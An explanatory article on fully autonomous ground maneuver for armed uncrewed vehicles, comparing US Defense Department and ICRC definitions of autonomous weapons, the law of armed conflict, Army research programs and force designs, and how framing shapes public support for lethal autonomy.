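# Fully Autonomous Ground Maneuver and Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Force

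## What are ground maneuver, autonomy and human control of force?

Fully autonomous ground maneuver is the idea of a land force whose machines drive themselves and make tactical decisions. The name dates from 2018, when the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory presented a concept he called "fully autonomous maneuver", meaning machines that work out how to move and act on a battlefield. This is much harder than crossing the same ground without hitting obstacles. Armies already use uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), some of which carry weapons. Once such a vehicle can choose its own position and shoot from it, someone has to settle how much of the decision to kill stays with a person. Diplomats and campaigners discuss this question in terms of meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use to be responsible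 for its effects.

### The functions of ground maneuver

The US Army's field manual on tactics, *FM 3-90* (2023), defines maneuver as "movement in conjunction with fires", where "fires" means the use of weapons against a target. The purpose is to gain and exploit a position of relative advantage, such as a ridge that overlooks the enemy's road or a covered route around their flank. All the US services share a similar definition. Becker and Zwolensky, two strategists on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, judged this shared definition to be probably the most accurate of the word's four official meanings, and they quoted a Marine colonel who thought maneuver came down to movement and fires.

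A truck that drives itself across a field isn't maneuvering, because maneuver is movement in relation to an enemy, combined with the use of weapons. The Army divides these elements among three separate "warfighting functions" (movement and maneuver, intelligence, and fires), which commanders have to synchronize with three others (command and control, sustainment, and protection).

For a group of armed vehicles the work breaks down more finely, into six functions:

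- Driving: steering, braking and staying out of ditches along a path that someone or something has already chosen.
- Choosing routes and positions: settling which way to approach and where to stop, given the cover, the view and the likely whereabouts of the enemy.
- Sensing: pointing cameras, radar or microphones and collecting what they pick up.
- Recognizing targets: detecting objects in that data and labeling them as possible targets, such as a tank or a person with a rifle.
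- Allocating fire: matching weapons to targets, so that each vehicle has something to shoot at and an order to shoot in.
- Firing: releasing the shot, including the choice of the exact moment.

An army can automate any one of these tasks and leave the rest to people. A supply vehicle may drive itself and carry no weapon. A vehicle that finds its own route may carry a gun that a soldier aims by radio. Software may only draw a box around a suspicious shape on a screen, while people do everything else.

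Armies have also used the reverse combination for years, in which a system uses force autonomously but does not drive itself. An active protection system detects and shoots down an incoming missile or rocket by itself while the crew drives the armored vehicle that carries it. A land mine doesn't move at all, but it senses a target and detonates without a person taking part in either step. Autonomy in movement and autonomy in the use of force can therefore each exist without the other.

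The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), the humanitarian organization that works to uphold the law of armed conflict, describes autonomous robots in general as systems that operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment. That description can apply to a single function or to a whole machine. A "fully autonomous" combat vehicle might drive fifty kilometers alone and then wait for a soldier to aim its gun, or it might receive an order to take a hill and perform all six functions itself. A listener therefore learns very little from the phrase about who or what does the killing unless the speaker names the functions.

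### In the loop, on the loop and remote control

Teleoperation is remote control by a person who continuously steers the vehicle or aims the weapon over a radio or cable link. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, uses the term "remotely operated platform" in its glossary for a machine that an operator actively controls without being on it. The operator of such a machine can make every choice about targets and force, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer. An uncrewed machine is therefore not necessarily autonomous, although news reports often treat the two words as synonyms.

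Two further terms describe a person's role when software handles more of the work. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, meaning each attack on a particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without needing approval, but a person watches and can stop it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or slow, an on-the-loop weapon will still fire, while an in-the-loop weapon will not. The Department of Defense calls the on-the-loop kind an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

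When the person is somewhere else, all of these arrangements depend on communications, which armies do not expect to be reliable. In *FM 3-90*, the Army tells its units to prepare for operations with degraded or minimal communications and warns that they may be within range of enemy jamming. When the link fails, a teleoperated vehicle loses its driver or gunner. An in-the-loop weapon cannot receive authorization to fire. An on-the-loop weapon keeps operating unsupervised unless its designers built it to stop. A weapon can therefore lose its human supervision partway through an attack without any change to the machine itself.

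The loop terms also describe only who has the formal power to approve or stop an attack, not how much that person understands. A soldier who approves a box on a screen after two seconds is formally in the loop, just like one who has watched the same target for ten minutes. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that the meaning of "human-in-the-loop" is drifting from hands-on remote control toward automated targeting, in which someone presses a "go" button with little idea of what the system is doing or why. They argue that manufacturers and armed forces now use the phrase mainly to reassure the public. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies and contains no measurements of how operators behave. They also say that public information about levels of autonomy is often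 vague, which makes it hard to establish how far the drift has gone.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon system

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This 2023 definition makes small changes to the one from 2012, including shortening "human operator" to "operator", which still means a person because the glossary defines it that way. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a commentary from the Brazilian Center for International Relations, found no internationally agreed definition but noted that the international debate had widely borrowed the 2012 one. Both versions count weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, because the supervisor can interrupt the weapon but it doesn't need their approval to attack.

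This definition depends mainly on the word "select", which the Department of Defense takes to mean identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. If an operator has done that, the weapon is only "semi-autonomous", even if software does nearly all the work of the six functions. The software can find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the chosen ones, time the shot and guide it in.

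The choice of target has to be fairly specific, so a target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not any tank of a given model. How soldiers use a weapon can matter as much as how it is engineered. A homing missile that locks on only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

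The ICRC's definition has almost the same core. Its earlier position was that autonomous weapon systems "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses "select and engage" as well. The ICRC also describes how an attack happens. A person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or some other signal, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement in favor of new rules, explains this profile as a generalized approximation of a type of target. An example would be the infrared signature and speed of one kind of military vehicle. The ICRC stresses that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

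Under the ICRC's definition, autonomous navigation does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, nor does locking on to a target that someone has already defined. The ICRC treats computer tools that only help people decide as a separate subject. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet the definition, since a crude mechanical trigger can be enough.

The two definitions give these results for machines that a ground force might use:

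| Machine | Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed supply vehicle that drives itself | Outside the directive | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Self-driving vehicle with a gun that a soldier aims and fires by radio | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Vehicle whose software tracks targets and times the shot after an operator has chosen each target | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |
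| Vehicle whose software picks targets and fires while an operator watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous weapon |
| Active protection system that intercepts incoming rockets by itself | Autonomous | Autonomous weapon |
| Land mine that a vehicle or person sets off | Outside the directive | Rudimentary autonomous weapon |

The clearest difference is in the last row, on mines. The Department of Defense excludes them from its directive, while the ICRC counts them as simple autonomous weapons and draws on the history of mine treaties to argue for new rules.

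A less obvious difference concerns groups of targets. Suppose an operator designates a particular column of tanks and the weapon then picks which tank to hit and when. The Department of Defense considers this semi-autonomous because the operator selected a specific group. The ICRC's text can be read either way. Someone defined the target beforehand, but the user doesn't know which tank the weapon will hit or when, which is what troubles the ICRC about autonomous weapons. The American test is also harder to apply to soldiers on foot. The directive's examples of a specific group are aircraft, tanks and ships, and it is unclear how long a squad scattered through a wood remains one discrete group.

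### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Four of its rules matter most for a ground force, and the ICRC sets them out as follows.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are.

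Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause harm to civilians or civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, so the number of deaths afterwards does not determine whether the attack was proportionate.

The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack once they learn that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

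Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering or who is defenseless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). A soldier can gain this protection within seconds, and armies have no single agreed sign for surrender. France, Belgium and some other states take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States, Canada and others take it to mean a wish to negotiate.

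The ICRC holds that these duties fall on the commanders and soldiers who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that these people cannot pass the legal judgment to a machine.

### The tree-line case

In a hypothetical case, a commander orders a platoon of eight armed UGVs to cross an open field and clear a tree line on the far side, which means removing all enemy forces from it. Each vehicle has a machine gun and cameras. The commander and an operator monitor the vehicles from the command post over a radio link.

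When the vehicles are halfway across, enemy jamming cuts their link to the command post, which can no longer receive pictures or send orders. The vehicles then meet several armed enemy soldiers, a wounded enemy soldier who can no longer fight, and a farmer who has no part in the fighting. Nobody at the command post knows that the wounded soldier or the farmer is there.

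## What would a fully autonomous ground force do, and what would people still decide?

The commander in the tree-line case gave an order and then lost contact with the vehicles carrying it out. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, had that kind of battlefield in mind in September 2018. He called his own term, "fully autonomous maneuver", heretical, and told a defense conference that "fully autonomous is more than just mobility, it's about decision-making" (Defense News, 2018).

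Kott was more specific about the decisions in *AI Will Reboot the Army's Battlefield*, an interview for AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics specialists. A vehicle would have to choose where to move based on the available concealment and the enemy's lines of fire, and anticipate traps such as hidden pits. It would refuel or recharge without help and right itself after rolling over. Kott said soldiers steering a robot by remote control through difficult ground manage only a few kilometers an hour, while the Army needed tens.

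None of these decisions is about whom to shoot. Kott listed weapons under a separate research priority, "distributed collaborative engagement", in which munitions would fly long distances, avoid defenses and converge on targets "selected by a human in the decision loop". He wanted to automate movement fully but keep a person in charge of choosing targets. The name "fully autonomous maneuver" is broader than his idea, because the Army defines maneuver as movement combined with fires.

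His most detailed division of labor appears in an article that is mostly about computer security. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army*, sketched seven types of intelligent machine or software that he expected in land warfare between about 2035 and 2050. Five of them bear on ground maneuver:

- The ground mover carries soldiers, supplies or weapons across rough country and plans "fairly complex tasks" from a soldier's general intent.
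- The information collector is a small drone or robot that chooses its own path and decides what to observe, while trying to stay hidden.
- The information interpreter is software that combines the collectors' reports and predicts what the enemy will do next.
- The planning agent writes plans for the other machines, compares alternatives by constant wargaming, and manages a fast battle "with limited guidance from humans".
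- The intelligent munition recognizes moving targets in cluttered terrain, evades countermeasures and divides up "authorized targets" with other munitions.

In this scheme, machines drive, choose routes and positions, sense, and recognize targets. They also allocate fire within a set of targets that somebody has authorized. Authorizing those targets is the main decision left to people, but Kott did not explain who would do it, how long the authorization would last, or how specific it would be. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, that specificity determines whether a munition counts as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon. Kott wrote that American munitions would comply with the department's restrictions, and he expected most intelligent munitions to attack enemy munitions and sensors.

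### Machines and soldiers on a hostile battlefield

*Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) describes what such a force would have to cope with. Kott and Ethan Stump were colleagues at the laboratory, but their chapter carries a disclaimer that the views are their own, not an official Army position.

Kott and Stump imagine soldiers and robots working as teammates on a very crowded battlefield. The robots range from insect-sized sensors to vehicles that carry troops. A future brigade might own several orders of magnitude more connected devices than a brigade did when they wrote. In a large city, where civilians own devices too, they thought it reasonable to expect millions per square kilometer. Soldiers would control certain systems tightly and others, such as unattended sensors, not at all, and the amount of control would change during the fight. The rules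 of engagement, the orders on when a force may use its weapons, would also change, and the machines would have to adjust to them.

Kott and Stump expected this teamwork to be difficult. They thought soldiers would find many of the machines' actions inexplicable, and that the machines would be poor at working out what soldiers intended, particularly when the soldiers were under extreme stress. This is a problem for a concept in which people contribute mainly by stating their intent.

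They also describe how a commander might direct a swarm too large to track machine by machine. The commander decides how many machines go but not which ones. Each machine decides at random whether to join a task, with a probability based on how many the task needs. Suppose the commander in the tree-line case wants four of the eight vehicles to go around the left side. Each vehicle then goes left with a probability of one half. Four will go on average, but exactly four will go only about 27 percent of the time, and in roughly one case in seven no more than two will. With 800 vehicles and a need for 400, the number would nearly always land within 10 percent of the goal, so the method suits large swarms better than platoons. The machines can also correct the probabilities as they go. In 2019 Kott and Stump described cooperation among ground vehicles as still mostly basic research.

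The enemy would jam the links among machines as well as those between machines and people. Jamming would also keep the vehicles from sending hard calculations to a data center, as small computers often do. Each vehicle would have to run its software on a light, low-power processor, and the group would have to cooperate with only occasional contact.

Software has a harder time learning on a battlefield than in a laboratory. Researchers had trained image recognition software on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, each with one main subject. A battlefield camera picks up half-hidden objects and rubble, hardly anyone labels the pictures, and the enemy changes its tactics before many examples accumulate. Kott told AFCEA that a military system might have a few dozen or a few hundred examples where commercial systems had millions. Kott and Stump hoped for progress from two techniques.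 In domain adaptation, software trained on plentiful data from peaceful settings adjusts to a new place after seeing a few examples. In meta-learning, engineers train software to learn quickly.

Both techniques imply software that keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Kott and Stump acknowledged that learned components can radically change what they do, which undermines the usual practice of testing each part in isolation. They expected engineers to regain the ability to formally prove a system correct, but only "eventually". Until then, a commander could be relying on a vehicle that behaves differently from the one testers approved.

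The chapter stressed deception more than any other problem. Researchers had already shown that small changes to an image can make a trained system misread it, that this also works on real objects in front of a camera, and that an attacker doesn't need to know how the system works. An enemy could also plant false examples in the machines' training data or infect them with malware. The chapter proposed checking each conclusion against other models and other kinds of data, so that a false image would also have to match the sound and radar data to fool the system.

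Kott and Stump judged all this "clearly far beyond the current state of AI". Part of that judgment is now out of date. Kott had also told AFCEA that AI could not hold a continuous conversation with a soldier about a shared task. By April 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), the laboratory had demonstrated robots that exchange information with soldiers in ordinary language. This is progress on teamwork, but it does not show that a robot can learn reliably from a handful of examples when an enemy has faked some of them.

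### Who would control the weapons

Kott and Stump discuss lethal force in two passages that are not entirely consistent. Early in the chapter, they describe munitions meant to have physical or cyber effects on the enemy and write, "These will not be autonomous; instead, they will be controlled by human warfighters." They immediately add that this depends on an assumption that everyone who fights on the future battlefield will comply with "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

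States were still debating whether to adopt such a ban. Kott and Stump noted that the Department of Defense already imposed strong restrictions of its own, but that nobody could predict what other countries might decide. Their promise of human control therefore depends on their forecast about the law being right and on enemies obeying that law. They don't describe any design feature of the machines that would guarantee human control, or say what the United States should do if an opponent ignores the ban.

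The other passage is in their discussion of how intelligent machines complicate a commander's job. Direct control of such machines, they write, "becomes impossible or limited to" decisions about "whether to take a specific destructive action". On a generous reading, this agrees with the earlier statement, since people would stop steering the machines but still decide whether to fire. But they also allow that direct control could become impossible altogether, and they don't explain when.

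People can keep control of some weapons even when radio links are jammed. A soldier who picks out a target and launches a homing missile at it, for example, needs no link afterward. But in the tree-line case, nobody had picked out the enemy soldiers as targets before the vehicles' link failed. If people control all the munitions, the vehicles must hold their fire, even while the enemy destroys them one by one.

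Kott and Stump discuss this risk for software that hunts malware on a vehicle's computers, but not for armed vehicles. They write that a person should be able to observe and direct the software, but that poor communications will often make this impossible, so it must act alone. It may then delete important files or disable a friendly computer. They argue that the force has to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy would cause if the software did nothing. This argument is fairly easy to accept because they limit the software's destructive actions to the computer it runs on. A commander whose armed vehicles were under fire could make the same argument for letting them act alone, but the damage would not be limited to a computer.

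The word "offensive" is also ambiguous. Kott and Stump accept autonomous defensive devices, such as active protection systems, but they don't say whether a vehicle that shoots back at the person who launched a rocket at it is still defending itself.

### The laboratory's research program

The Army Research Laboratory pursued autonomous movement through a program called Artificial Intelligence for Maneuver and Mobility (AIMM). An outside panel had examined the laboratory's research on intelligent vehicles in July 2017, and the National Academies' *2017-2018 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2019) reports the panel's findings. The researchers hoped to demonstrate, within five to seven years, a team of largely autonomous ground and air robots that would form a "security bubble" around soldiers on foot in a city.

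The panel liked much of the work but found no common benchmarks and too few realistic battle scenarios. Without shared tests, no one could tell how close the separate pieces were to a working robot team. The panel observed that detecting the movement of a dancer's dark silhouette against a white background is very different from finding hidden snipers in noisy video of a city street. It urged the researchers to test their methods on physical robots.

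The Army presented AIMM in 2020 as a way to relieve soldiers of driving. The Army's *Army researchers augment combat vehicles with AI* describes the aim as reducing distractions on the battlefield. In Aerotech News's version, program manager John Fossaceca said he did not want soldiers operating remote-controlled vehicles "with their heads down". He wanted the vehicles "to be fully autonomous" and to work as teammates. One would be a robotic combat vehicle that operates independently of the main, crewed vehicle.

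The program had two lines of work, off-road driving and decisions that take account of context. Its researchers started with software that an earlier ten-year robotics alliance had built for perception, navigation, planning, control and reasoning. The programs in it share a "world model", a running record of what the vehicle has learned about its surroundings. Fossaceca planned to make the vehicles reliable at a few narrow tasks before trying anything more general, and to do it with much less training data than self-driving cars need.

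Fossaceca's example of context was a roadblock. A fallen tree may be there by chance, and the vehicle only has to find a way around it, but sandbags may mean an ambush, and the system should warn the driver. The program was described as "fully autonomous" but evidently still included a driver. Fossaceca also said the system would explain its suggestions so that a soldier could approve a choice or intervene. That gives people a role in decisions about movement, but in the Army's accounts, neither he nor the later managers explained who would fire a robotic combat vehicle's weapon.

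AIMM was still running in April 2025. Its manager by then, Udam Silva, told the Army's press office that vehicles could drive themselves through dense vegetation "at operational speeds", though he gave no figures. The program had also started working on tactical behaviors such as using cover, staying concealed and keeping formation. A separate laboratory program was developing tools that show soldiers when a robot has departed from its plan and why, so they can correct it.

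The work has since spread to outside groups. The Army Research Laboratory called for research proposals in its *Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver Collaborative Research Program* (March 2024). Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does military research, worked with the Army's scientists on robots that try to reach a location without being seen. Their software models which parts of the terrain an observer could see, simplifies the ground into a network of places and connections, and recalculates the robot team's routes as new threats appear. This planning is much closer to Kott's decision-making than driving through bushes is.

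Overland AI, which makes software for self-driving military vehicles, has also been working with the laboratory. The U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) describes how they cooperate with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and with the Army office responsible for ground combat vehicles. This cooperation has brought the research closer to the people who buy vehicles. The Army has published much less on the part of Kott's idea about the use of force.

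### The Army's earlier plans

Kott's concept had precedents. In 1997 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which works out what future forces will need, listed an "autonomous unmanned capability" among its requirements. The machines would watch the battlefield from the ground or air, assess the data and develop courses of action "consistent with the commander's intent". They would then "employ combat power", including lethal munitions, to achieve the commander's objectives. They would also control terrain. The passage doesn't require a person to approve an attack, and on paper it gave machines more authority over lethal force than Kott's concept did two decades later.

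The National Academies' *Operational and Technical Requirements*, part of a study from around 2002, quotes the requirement. The study's expert committee was advising the Army on UGVs for Future Combat Systems, a program to replace much of the Army's equipment with a network of crewed and uncrewed systems. In April 2002 the program's lead contractor asked industry for proposals on 43 technologies, including three UGVs: a small scouting robot that a soldier could carry, a one-ton "mule" for supplies or reconnaissance, and a six-ton armed reconnaissance vehicle with a turret for missiles and a gun. The Defense Department canceled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

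The committee complained that the Army had specified how fast a UGV should cross different terrain, but not tactical behavior such as choosing a stealthy approach or a firing position behind a rise. Kott drew the same distinction between mobility and decision-making 16 years later. Under the test of autonomy the committee proposed, an Army vehicle should get from A to B without help and survive in the presence of an enemy about as well as a crewed vehicle would. An unarmed person should not be able to disable it by throwing a blanket over its sensors. The committee added that a UGV with lethal weapons needs a fail-safe way for people to interrupt or override it.

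The committee invented several example vehicles to judge which technologies were ready, and stressed that these were illustrations, not recommended requirements. Two of them show that designers can treat the decision to fire very differently even when both vehicles move by themselves.

The Wingman accompanies a crewed combat vehicle. The section leader aboard that vehicle tells the Wingman roughly where to go, and it finds its own way and adjusts its position for cover and a clear view. It recognizes enemy vehicles and recommends when to fire. A person makes a "go or no-go" decision on each recommendation. It may use only non-lethal weapons on its own, against people who come too close.

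The Hunter-Killer team sets ambushes. It has at least ten "killer" vehicles, each carrying up to five small scouts, and it can travel up to 300 kilometers there and back and wait at the site for 30 days. When the scouts detect movement, software determines whether it is the enemy. The killers calculate the enemy force's size and let it pass if it is too strong. Otherwise they notify their base and attack, though someone at the base "may have to signal approval", depending on the rules of engagement. The whole team answers to an on-duty staff officer at a headquarters.

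The committee recognized that circumstances could change during a month-long ambush. Its list of news that the base might need to pass on included the arrival of an ally whose vehicles resemble the enemy's, the expected movement of noncombatants, and a cease-fire. But it named no fallback for the team if the link failed, although it gave a simple teleoperated search robot a fail-safe mode for a lost link. The team's software was supposed to sort people into friends, foes and noncombatants, but the committee did not explain how the software would treat an enemy soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects even though he is still recognizably the enemy.

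### Two other designs for a land force

*Future Combat Unit* (Østevold, Bakstad and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, assumes that armies will still have platoons, companies, battalions and brigades in 2035–40 and beyond. Uncrewed vehicles, better sensors, augmented reality and long-range missiles are among the technologies that might change how these units fight. Crewed and uncrewed platforms would work in teams.

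Østevold and colleagues also stress communications, including protection against jamming, because platforms and units need them to work together. Kott and Stump assume that the enemy will break the links and conclude that machines must manage without them. This difference matters for any force that wants to keep a human in the loop. However, Østevold and colleagues do not say in their English summary who would decide to fire.

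Dave Rowland, a retired US Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, published their design with West Point's Modern War Institute on September 29, 2026. They argue that drones and long-range weapons have made large formations easy to find and hit, so an army that wants to maneuver should send machines first. Some autonomous systems would move ahead of crewed units to locate the enemy, obstacles and usable routes. Others would jam or deceive the enemy, shoot down drones, or carry supplies through exposed areas.

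Rowland and Hester mainly argue that a robot or two changes little, and that autonomy begins to matter when a brigade has enough machines to fight in a different way. A brigade can't field that many if every vehicle needs its own operator, so they expect soldiers to progress from operating single machines to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams, and finally to commanding autonomous formations through mission command. Under mission command, a superior states the purpose and limits of a task, and the subordinate chooses how to do it. Armies developed it for human subordinates, who can be expected to understand why an order was given and to answer for what they do.

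They don't claim such formations are ready. They note that Ukraine's UGVs have proved useful for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, but most are still remote-controlled or have limited autonomy. They want brigades to train with large numbers of machines now, to find the failures before the technology is perfect. Military Times does not report who would choose targets or approve fire in their brigade. That omission is serious under mission command, because an order to clear a tree line could leave both decisions to the subordinate.

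On October 1, 2026, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Military Times reports that the command's priorities for fielding by fiscal year 2028 include combat vehicles, reconnaissance and "autonomous fires", but does not describe what part people would play in those fires.

### Who decides in each proposal

The committee from around 2002 assigned the decision to fire most clearly, but its examples were hypothetical. In the table, "not stated" means not stated in the report's English summary for Norway, and not stated in the Military Times account for Rowland and Hester.

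| Proposal | Route | Position | Target | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army requirement, 1997 | Machine, from the commander's intent | Machine, from the commander's intent | Not stated | Machine; human approval not mentioned |
| Wingman, National Academies | Machine, within the leader's directions | Leader picks the area, machine the exact spot | Machine recommends, person decides | Person |
| Hunter-Killer, National Academies | Machines | Machines, at an ambush site chosen in advance | Machines, under programmed rules | Machines; person approves if the rules of engagement require it |
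| Kott's concept, with Kott and Stump | Machine, from a soldier's intent | Machine | Person authorizes; how specifically is not stated | Person, if combatants obey a ban; procedure under jamming not stated |
| AIMM program | Machine; soldier can approve or intervene | Machine; soldier can approve or intervene | Not stated | Not stated |
| Norway's Future Combat Unit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
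| Rowland and Hester's brigade | Machines in the final stage, within a commander's limits | Machines in the final stage, within a commander's limits | Not stated | Not stated |

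## How are the proposals presented to defense audiences, and do their arguments hold?

Kott presented his concept on September 5, 2018, at the Defense News Conference in Arlington, Virginia. He sat on a panel about artificial intelligence with Jon Rambeau, a vice president of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Rear Admiral David Hahn of the Office of Naval Research, and Major General William Cooley of the Air Force Research Laboratory. All four worked for organizations that develop military technology, and nobody on the panel represented groups that want to ban autonomous weapons.

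Five days earlier, governments had finished a round of talks in Geneva on whether to restrict such weapons. Kelsey Atherton, who covered the panel for Defense News, thought these talks were probably the orthodoxy that made Kott's idea look "heretical". Kott talked mostly about the difficult terrain. He told the audience to take the angst about self-driving cars and "multiply it by orders of magnitude", because a battlefield full of rubble and broken vehicles is much less orderly than a road. He called the machines "mobile intelligent entities" and asked how armies would adjust to "new intelligent beings".

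The comparison with cars works well for driving but badly for weapons, because a self-driving car that hurts someone has malfunctioned, while an armed vehicle that hurts someone may be working as intended. Atherton wrote that the panel's answers "skirted around the edges of lethal autonomy" and dealt with other kinds of autonomy that Defense Department policy would allow. Rambeau said industry had to develop its systems within the department's limits. Kott said there was "strong suspicion" that America's rivals "may not" do the same, "but for us, this is the policy."

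Atherton described that policy as mandating a human in the loop, but the department's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Readers who relied on his description would have thought the United States had given a stronger guarantee than it had.

### Two versions of one article

Atherton's article circulates with two different openings. The one now on the Defense News site says that artificial intelligence makes people think of killer robots, but that the Army laboratory's work is "actually far more practical". The other says a killer robot by any other name is "far more palatable to the general public" and suggests that this may be partly why Kott chose the term "mobile intelligent entities". The second opening appears in at least two copies, Asymmetric Dialogue's *Fully autonomous maneuver coming to the battlefields of the future* (2018), a blog post, and Defense News'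 *Fully autonomous 'mobile intelligent entities' coming to the battlefields of the future* (2018), a reprint dated September 7. Both say the panel took place "yesterday", so they are probably the earlier text.

The three versions also differ after the first paragraph. In the blog copy, Kott lists "errors" and "ethics" among the worries about self-driving cars, and Atherton writes that Kott understands the ethical concern. The reprint has an ellipsis in place of those two words but keeps the remark about ethics. The version on the Defense News site also has the ellipsis, but it replaces the remark with a statement that, for Kott, "the challenge of autonomy is a practical one". The criticism that Kott "likely overstates" how much his critics agree with each other appears only in the blog copy.

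It is unknown who changed the wording or why. An editor could have had a legitimate reason, since the "palatable" opening guesses at Kott's motives without evidence. But the change also alters the account of his argument, in which he now compares two engineering problems rather than two ethical ones.

### Teammates, aided recognition and a human in the loop

The U.S. Army's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots* (2019) also uses reassuring language. It quotes Stuart Young, the manager of a research alliance of government, companies and universities, who wanted robots "to go from tools to teammates". He had a practical point, because a soldier has to operate a tool, whereas a teammate can do its part of the job unaided. But "teammate" also suggests that the machine shares the responsibility, which "tool" does not. *How to Engage the Public* (2015), a paper on surveys about autonomous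 weapons, identifies describing robots as if they were people as a possible source of bias in the answers.

Engineers abbreviate the software that finds targets as ATR, and the A can stand for "automated" or "aided". According to a September 2020 report by the journalist Sydney Freedberg, which Asymmetric Dialogue reposted, the Army consistently says "aided" because it dislikes the implication that software would replace human judgment. The software can be identical under either name, and it is an aid only if the procedure for using it requires a person to check the result before anyone shoots.

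Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who oversaw the Army's robotic combat vehicle program, told Freedberg that a human always looks at the sensor image before deciding to attack. He said that firing without a human in the loop was probably "technologically feasible", but that the Army would keep one because it was "an ethics-based organization". Phil Osteen, a roboticist at the Army laboratory, had promised in 2019 that there would always be a human in the loop, but only "as far as the United States is concerned". Kott, Coffman and Osteen were each describing a policy that other people could change, and by Coffman's account there would probably be no technical obstacle to changing it.

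Unlike some advocates, Peter Milani states plainly what he is proposing. He wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, apparently around 2020, as a submission for the Australian Army's concept for robotics in 2040. He defines his subject as any armed uncrewed vehicle that can use its weapon without a human "directly approving each engagement". He thinks such machines will eventually dominate war, probably after some decades, and he discusses their ethics before he describes their uses.

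### How framing changes support

Experiments suggest that the name matters less than Atherton assumed in the "palatable" opening. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots", a phrase she chose because it presents robots as soldiers. In a second question, she compared "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots". Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and none beyond the margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons under either name.

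Carpenter and Kevin Young later tested whether science fiction was responsible for the opposition. They surveyed another 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and asked which films and shows about killer robots they had seen. Half were asked about the films and shows first. Carpenter and Young reported in Good Authority that neither the "killer robots" label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on respondents overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially after the reminder.

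Information about what the weapons would achieve has a much larger effect. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and he concluded that it was too early to say public opposition showed that they violate the public conscience. (A provision in the law of armed conflict, the Martens Clause, refers to "the dictates of public conscience", so both sides care about the polls.)

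Carpenter objected to Horowitz's survey in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) and in a comment on his reply. Her own survey had found that even a majority of military personnel opposed autonomous weapons. She argued that Horowitz had asked people to consider only short-term military necessity and ignore matters such as civilian deaths, in effect asking them to set aside their consciences. Horowitz admitted that he had not included a condition in which autonomous weapons performed worse than other weapons. He said he left it out because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to test how firm that opposition was.

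Both have a point. Horowitz's experiment is good evidence that a favorable presentation persuades people, at least in his convenience sample of Americans. It doesn't show what people would think after hearing the cases for and against together, which is closer to what "conscience" ought to mean.

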